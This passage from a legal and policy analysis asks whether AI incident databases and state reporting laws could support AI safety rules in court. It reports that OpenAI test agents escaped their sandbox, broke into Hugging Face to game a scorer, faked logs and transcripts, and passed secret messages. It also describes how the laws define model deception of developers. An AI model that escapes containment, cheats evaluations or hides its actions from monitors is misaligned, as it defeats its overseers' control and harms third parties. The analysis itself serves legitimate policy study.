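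The same problem limits a 2026 hackathon forecast that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. The forecasters fitted a standard statistical model for counts to the yearly totals, allowing for faster growth after 2021 and giving recent years more weight. They tested the method by predicting 2022 to 2024 from earlier data. It did not beat a simple projection of the recent average in every year, though it did much better in 2024, when the total jumped. The forecasters assume that growth will not level off, and they stress that they are predicting recorded incidents, not all AI harm. A state could cite the forecast to show that regulators will have more reports to read, but not to show that AI systems will become more dangerous.

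### How severe the recorded harm is

For a law about catastrophes, the severity of incidents matters more than their number, and most entries are much less severe than what SB 53 describes. Of Atherton's 148, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 concern political influence, and 19 concern failures such as invented citations in legal briefs. Only 11 fall into the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Across the whole database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that malicious actors account for more incidents than any other risk category, and that the vast majority of those are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

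Even a deadly event may fall outside SB 53. One of the 148 entries concerns an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. The law excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so California would have to argue that the strike was unlawful before it could use the event as evidence.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* grades each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten kinds of harm. It presents the results in interactive charts, and the accompanying findings give no overall share for severe and catastrophic incidents. According to the tracker, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores on several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, growing faster than the total number of incidents. An incident with a high score may not meet SB 53's definition, because some of the ten categories,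 such as harm to human rights, are not part of it.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, produced an older set of grades by having two people classify each incident independently. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 99 incidents with a severity grade: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. About 6% were graded severe, the highest grade listed. The sample is small and covers only an early part of the database, so the share could be quite different now.

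People also disagree about severity when they read the same reports. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts each graded ten incidents on all ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call that "fair". Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low standard. A state that told a court how many AI incidents had been "severe" would be presenting a language model's reading of news stories, on a question where two experts often differed.

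### A test against mandatory crash reports

Driverless cars are a rare case in which researchers can compare a database with a more complete record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used those reports to check whether the AI Incident Database's 75 driverless-car incidents from 2014 to early 2025 were enough to tell when the problem was growing or shrinking.

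The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for delays of up to six months produced no significant correlation. Abraham and colleagues then used a method from epidemiology to sort each month into one of six phases, from no evidence of any incident, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They did this separately for the database and the state's reports.

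The two results agreed in 15.3% of the 85 months compared, while chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest improvement possible, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. That is close to zero, so the database gave almost no information about which phase the official data showed. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, but the official reports put no month in the no-incident phase.

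The comparison was not entirely fair to the database, because its entries include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's testing data would not cover. Abraham and colleagues also found that reading the news reports closely, with some knowledge of the industry, revealed turning points that the statistics had missed, such as the expansion and later withdrawal of the robotaxi company Cruise. But they had already analysed the state's data, so this was not a blind test. Incidents per million miles seemed to be falling, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from no change.

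No official count exists for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 incidents, estimating exposure from the popularity of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub and media interest from Google searches. The adjusted level of risk jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for 43 months. This result held when they varied their assumptions, which makes it more credible than the raw count. Caution is still warranted, because similar methods failed when checked against official data on driverless cars.

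The government lost in *Playboy* because the Court reasoned that a widespread harm would have produced more complaints. A state facing the same argument over an AI safety rule could answer that incident databases miss most minor harms, which the crash reports support. This answer is much weaker for catastrophes, because journalists would not overlook an event that killed 50 people, although they might not learn that an AI model had contributed to it.

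### Missing causes

A news story can show that a chatbot gave bad advice without explaining why, and the company that knows why usually does not add its account. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system into use). Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025 and found tagged responses to only 48 incidents. They also found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded what victims, legislators or other people had said, and others quoted a company's reply to a journalist. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages. In those statements, the companies promised improvement but revealed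 almost nothing about what had gone wrong.

In 9.4% of incidents, the database listed neither the developer nor the deployer, and 80% of these incidents involved deepfakes. Such incidents are very weak support for SB 53, because when nobody knows whose model was involved, a state cannot easily argue that duties on large developers would have helped.

Kumar and colleagues come closer to recording causes. They note whether the agent acted, was the target of an attack, or produced output that a person acted on. Of their 487 records, 92 involved no attacker, and in 87 of these a real party suffered harm. This supports one narrow claim a state might need, that agents sometimes do damage without an attacker.

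Kumar and colleagues write that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved realised harm, but the share rose to 40% when they left out the ten sources that supplied the most records. Security researchers publish many weaknesses that nobody has exploited, so the percentage depends heavily on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. An opposing lawyer would certainly raise that, though it is less damaging because they do not estimate risk.

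### Using an entry in court

A state can more safely use databases to show that a type of harm happens at all. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded total as a "hard lower bound", since true harm cannot be less than what people have recorded. That holds only if the records are true, and the AI Incident Database accepts allegations. Its entries also do not all count the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one person's suicide. The twelve from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few summarised warnings or company statements about large numbers of users. Three others described safety tests and involved no user in distress.

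The databases also do little to verify the reports they collect. The OECD states that it "does not independently verify" the material from news outlets. Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Abraham and colleagues report that a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and that four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A legislature that cited the newspaper, the blog post and the underlying news stories would seem to have three sources, but it would be citing the same evidence three times.

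How much these weaknesses matter depends on where the state uses the evidence. Legislators can rely on news reports, but at trial a news story offered to prove what happened is usually hearsay. An expert may be able to rely on a database to form an opinion, but the other side can then question the expert about each of these weaknesses.

The state would do better to follow an entry's links to a court judgment, a police file or a regulator's findings. But the entries with the best proof are often the least relevant. Several of Atherton's 148 entries concern lawyers whom judges sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented, and a judge's order is an official finding. A July 2026 entry in the same list describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that reportedly used a language model to attack a company's database. This is much closer to the cyberattacks that SB 53 describes, but the entry's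 title includes the word "reportedly", and a court would need the underlying technical evidence to know how much the model had done on its own.

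## Incident reports required by law

Public databases rarely record why an AI system did harm, but a law can require a company that knows the cause to explain it. California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the largest models to report certain dangerous events, and those reports could in principle show a court causes that newspapers could not. So far they give states very little evidence, because few events must be reported and the reports are confidential.

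### What developers must report, and to whom

California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, anyone who trains a model above the law's computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California only encourages reports for models below the threshold.

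New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words but allow much less time to report one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both start the reporting period once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firms Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, but the section on incident reports sets no later date.

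| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| First yearly summary due | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

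A report can be very short. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies for reporting, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved its internal use of a model. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

### The four categories

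A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer in the circumstances described below.

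Under these laws, deception is the only kind of incident that a company must report before anyone has been harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

An event falls into the deception category only if it meets several conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques", a term none of the laws defines. Falsifying a log clearly qualifies, but breaking through a security barrier may not. The model must also deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not count, and it must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This last condition depends on the model's purpose, and purpose is hard to establish even for a person.

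The event must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, developers would have to report results from their own tests of whether a model will deceive them. Finally, the model must act in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The laws do not specify a baseline for the increase, and "demonstrates" seems to require more than a suspicion.

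### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only California's law was in force. Because nobody was physically injured and the financial harm was limited, the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion only if it qualified as deception.

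KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), think the exclusion arguably does not apply. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company. The wording supports their reading, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception.

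They are less sure that the agents deceived anyone. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may amount to deceiving the company. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions.

Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and an intrusion that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI's critics could reasonably answer that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as two routes to catastrophe, and that the agents did both. The intrusion lacked the scale of a catastrophe, but a law that requires evidence of increased risk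 should not require the harm itself.

The state reached the opposite result. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, had told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The site's account does not specify which element he thought was missing. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings are much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had when Arnold and Llerena wrote, or probably when Snow testified.

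A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and the state has no special reason to hear under an AI safety law about every case in which criminals break into an AI company. But the defense does not fully answer the criticism, because in this case the company's own models carried out the intrusion.

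Snow's answer could cause trouble for California in court. If the state offered the intrusion as evidence of catastrophic risk, a challenger would quote the state's own emergency office as finding that the event fell below a threshold that includes "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could reply that an event can miss the threshold because deception wasn't proven, whatever the event shows about risk. That reply would be more convincing if the office had publicly explained its reasoning.

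### Why the most useful reports never arrive

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the duty is circular. Incident reports are meant to help the government find out how dangerous a model is, but a developer has to report a harmless event only if the event already demonstrates increased danger. Deciding that may take an investigation, which the developer carries out itself. If it concludes that the event does not demonstrate increased danger, it sends nothing, and officials have no facts with which to check the decision.

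A developer that reports deception must also give its reasons, and so must state in writing that its model has shown an increased risk of catastrophe. A company that is unsure therefore has an incentive to decide that the event did not qualify. New York and Illinois reduce this problem slightly by requiring a report once the developer has a reasonable belief, rather than certainty, that the event qualifies, but that belief must still cover every element of the definition.

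Arnold and Llerena also argue that if developers report only mass harm, the government will learn little that it does not already know. This is slightly overstated, because officials would hear of a poisoning that killed 60 people without SB 53, but they might not discover that a model had given the poisoner expert advice. Reports of actual harm could therefore help prove causation, although by then a state would need little further proof that the danger was real.

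Outsiders cannot tell from the lack of public reports whether developers have had no incidents to report or have failed to report them. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The European Union's duties

The European Union requires reports of smaller harms. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report is due once the provider establishes a causal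 link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules, so Article 73 has had little chance to produce evidence.

Article 73 would not naturally apply to a general-purpose model under test in a laboratory. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out the details. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack or the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. They must report even if they only have a reasonable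 suspicion that the model caused the breach. They must also send updates while the incident continues and, within 60 days of resolving it, a final report that includes the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits this category far better than any of California's. Lawyers could still argue about whether the breach was "serious" and whether the code covers unreleased models, since one of the models involved was not yet on the market. But nobody would have to decide whether the agents were deceptive or whether the event showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

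An American state could probably make little public use of European incident reports, because the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. California officials might learn something that way but not be free to present it in open court.

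### Whether a state could use the reports as evidence

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. In California and Illinois, officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after giving strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. Legislators could therefore rely on the reports when writing a new law, but would have difficulty describing them in its public findings.

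A confidential report can still be admissible. None of the three reporting sections bars a state from offering one in court, and a judge could accept it under seal and let only the lawyers read it. This would work best if the company challenging the law had filed the report itself. A judge would be less comfortable ruling against one developer based on a rival's secret report, and courts generally prefer to base constitutional rulings on public evidence. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court upheld the law without using the government's classified evidence.

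The yearly summaries are the only part of the system likely to become public. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing. Under an earlier draft, the attorney general would have published the summary, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the duty to publish is now less clear. The official listing has a space for a link to each report.

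The summary may help show that reportable incidents happen, but it will be poor evidence of anything more. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public will not learn which models were responsible. Without that information, a court could not examine what a model contributed or whether a milder rule would have prevented the harm. The hearsay rule could also keep the summary out at trial. Courts often admit an agency's findings from an official investigation, but an office that only compiles what developers have told it has not made findings.

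A summary listing no incidents could even hurt the state. A challenger could cite *Playboy* and argue that a year of mandatory reporting had revealed none. California's best answer would be that it defines incidents narrowly, and its emergency office has already read the definition as excluding the Hugging Face intrusion. That answer should work, but California would in effect be conceding that the reporting system does not measure the danger.

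### How other fields limit the use of reports

Governments that want candid reports often promise not to use them against the people who make them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in any suit for damages over the accident. Courts apply this rule mainly to the Board's conclusions, such as its finding of probable cause, and usually admit the investigators' factual reports.

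Pilots and air traffic controllers can report unsafe events, including near misses, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names before the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sees the reports. The regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. It will also waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the previous five years.

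Makers of medical devices have less protection. Under federal regulations, filing a report with the Food and Drug Administration is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and the company can still deny that it did. The agency puts many device reports in a public database. Congress gave hospitals more protection by barring private litigants from using hospitals' reports in civil suits unless the hospital knew that the information was false.

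None of these limits stops a government from citing incident reports to justify a safety rule. They protect those who file them from punishment or liability, and a company that challenges a rule under the First Amendment normally seeks an injunction, not damages over an accident. A state could therefore shield AI developers from damages claims based on their incident reports and still use the reports to defend its law.

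SB 53's reporting section contains no such protection. It exempts reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists, but the exemption probably would not stop an injured person from demanding a report in a lawsuit. The developer's explanation of why the event was so dangerous would help that person's case, which gives the developer another reason to conclude that an event does not qualify.

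The medical-device rules also offer a way around the circularity. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that injured nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Under the same test, an AI developer would consider what might have followed if the agents had broken into a hospital, which is easier to judge than whether the intrusion demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

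### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and the duty would cover models that a company uses only internally. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple first notice, with a fuller account after the company has dealt with the event. Companies could combine and anonymise some reports. An agency would have the power to write detailed rules and investigate.

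State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the intrusion. He may be right, because SB 1047 did not require deception. But it applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have raised the same objection about that requirement.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This approach works only if the state learns about those risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

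A broader reporting duty would be more open to legal challenge. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the attorney general, partly because officials rarely used the filings to detect fraud. That case concerned freedom of association, which AI incident reports hardly threaten. Still, a state that demands many more reports should be able to show that officials read and act on them.

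California had not widened its incident reporting duty by early December 2026. The yearly review that SB 53 requires covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not "critical safety incident", so any change will have to come from the Legislature. Two related bills have become law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither changes incident reporting, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them. That announcement, dated 18 November, recommends expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

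OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). At an Assembly hearing in late October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Four lawmakers had drafted bills by 1 December, and Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). The new Legislature takes office on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he wants the law to require "full incident reporting".

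## Three investigated incidents

Incident databases contain thousands of poorly documented events, and state reporting laws have so far produced almost nothing that a court could use. A government defending an AI safety rule will therefore rely heavily on the few events that companies, police or outside researchers have investigated closely. OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the known damage was small. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but how much AI helped them is in dispute. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to do most of the work in a spying campaign, but it published little that outsiders could check.

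### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on two of the models escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose model had attacked it. By then it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility five days after the disclosure. In late August it published a long technical report, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes.

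| Date in 2026 | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The intruders were its own models, under internal test |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May |
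| 26 August | OpenAI | Its full account, including warnings that its staff had missed |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group | An outside analysis of how the agents behaved |

Each company had gathered evidence before it knew about the other's, so a company challenging a safety law could hardly deny that the intrusion happened or that AI agents carried it out. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

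The August report also described how the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face said in July that it had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

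OpenAI's conduct looked worse as more details emerged. In July it described the test environment as "highly isolated" and credited its security team with discovering the activity. In August it disclosed that, as early as late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the same hacking test, and the people on call decided they did not need to stop it.

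In its summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". The difference may matter legally because "should have" comes close to admitting fault.

The missed warnings could help a state in two ways. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and a company whose staff had watched agents break out of their limits in May would struggle to argue that a worse breakout in July was unforeseeable. The warnings are also evidence on whether voluntary disclosure is enough. OpenAI volunteered a great deal of information, but it took five weeks to explain that its staff had seen the signs, although it was still investigating for most of that time.

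### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They describe the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the signs in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added: whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine:

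- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or how well the company investigated it;
- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour.

A state would badly want answers on the broader pattern and on more severe harm, because they would help show whether the danger is general and whether it could grow. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' work to Mission Local but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

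OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They estimate that this material covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. They counted roughly 1,200 agents using the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They could not use the model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

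An opposing lawyer could question the report on several grounds. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, although METR states that the report notes any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because the transcripts were too long to read, the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

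METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Few expert witnesses are so candid, and a judge would probably find METR more credible for it. But the disclosure confirms that the investigators depended on the goodwill of the company they were investigating.

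CrowdStrike, a security company, checked OpenAI's understanding of the break-in, but OpenAI writes that it hired such experts "to assist counsel". Companies often arrange investigations this way to claim legal privilege over the results. A state that wanted CrowdStrike's working papers might have to go to court for them, although judges have sometimes ordered companies to hand over similar reports after data breaches.

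State officials can ask the questions METR could not. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, Axios reported, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

### What remains disputed about the intrusion

Experts disagree with OpenAI about how strong the confinement was. OpenAI says it had tested the environment and that the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment seemed neither well confined nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the test "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should have cut the environment off completely from the outside world. Keirstead, a critic quoted by The Stack, said physically blocking outbound connections is standard practice in high-security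 tests.

Whether the test environment was badly built matters in court because it affects the remedy. If any competent company could have contained the agents, a challenger can call the intrusion one company's mistake, which ordinary computer-crime and negligence law already covers, but if the agents beat a reasonable defence, every developer testing such models has the same problem. The evidence partly supports both explanations. The agents found new flaws, but OpenAI also left them a connection to a shared internal service and did not act on what its staff had seen.

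The missing safeguards raise a similar problem. OpenAI had removed the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and during this test it was not running the monitors that read models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In an evaluation designed after the incident, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

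A developer would cite that figure to argue that the intrusion shows little about the products people can buy. A state could answer that SB 53 also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and that the intrusion happened during such use. It could add that the figure comes from OpenAI and that METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards. METR did say that the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, which gives OpenAI's position some independent support.

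People also argue about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended rather than malice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

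A court could avoid this argument because SB 53 does not mention malice. The law's test is whether people were supervising the model and whether it evaded their control. No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not discover it until a week after its agents had finished. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that the instructions limited the agents to one specified method, and that agents joined the attack despite reasoning that it was outside their task.

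The agents' purpose is less clear than it seemed in July. OpenAI first thought that they broke in to steal the test's answers. METR concluded that they already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could disguise their cheating. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. That weakens any claim that they were deceiving OpenAI. Such deception would have been relevant to whether the company had to report the event.

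The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that frontier models can carry out a serious cyberattack without human direction. It proves little about severity, since nobody was hurt and the disclosed damage is far below a billion dollars. A state would still have to argue that such events could become much worse.

### Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during pre-release testing. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

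These cases fill part of the gap that METR's terms left. Similar intrusions at three competing developers suggest a problem with testing such models at all, whereas a single one could be a freak event at a careless company. The cases do not show how often such intrusions happen because, as KQED pointed out in July, no law requires developers to disclose containment failures to the public. Developers may also have searched their records more thoroughly after OpenAI's announcement, which would produce a cluster of disclosures even if the rate of incidents had not changed.

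### The Binance theft

Hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance in late October 2026, over six times the $1 billion at which SB 53 treats a loss as catastrophic. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a group of North Korean state hackers, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool.

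The AI tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this was the only new thing about the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal is probably right that the thieves' methods were mostly old. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and accounts of that theft centred on a compromised software developer, not on AI. But an attack made up almost entirely of familiar steps can still depend on one new one. The hijacked tool contributed materially to the loss if it gave the thieves access they could not otherwise have got, but not if it only saved them a few days. Neither Segal's remark nor the FBI's identification of the thieves shows which was the case. Binance also has a reason to stress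 an unusual method, since customers may forgive a novel attack more readily than poor security.

A state citing the theft in support of SB 53 would also have trouble with the statute's wording. It would have to show that the tool ran on a frontier model, and the clause on unsupervised crimes would probably not apply if the hackers were directing the tool. The state could instead rely on the clause about models that evade control, but "evade" suggests an act by the model, and in this case people took control of the tool.

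The theft is much better evidence for rules on how businesses protect AI tools with access to money or sensitive systems than for rules on what developers must publish. Requiring developers to publish risk assessments might not have stopped thieves from hijacking a tool inside an exchange.

### Anthropic's report of a spying campaign

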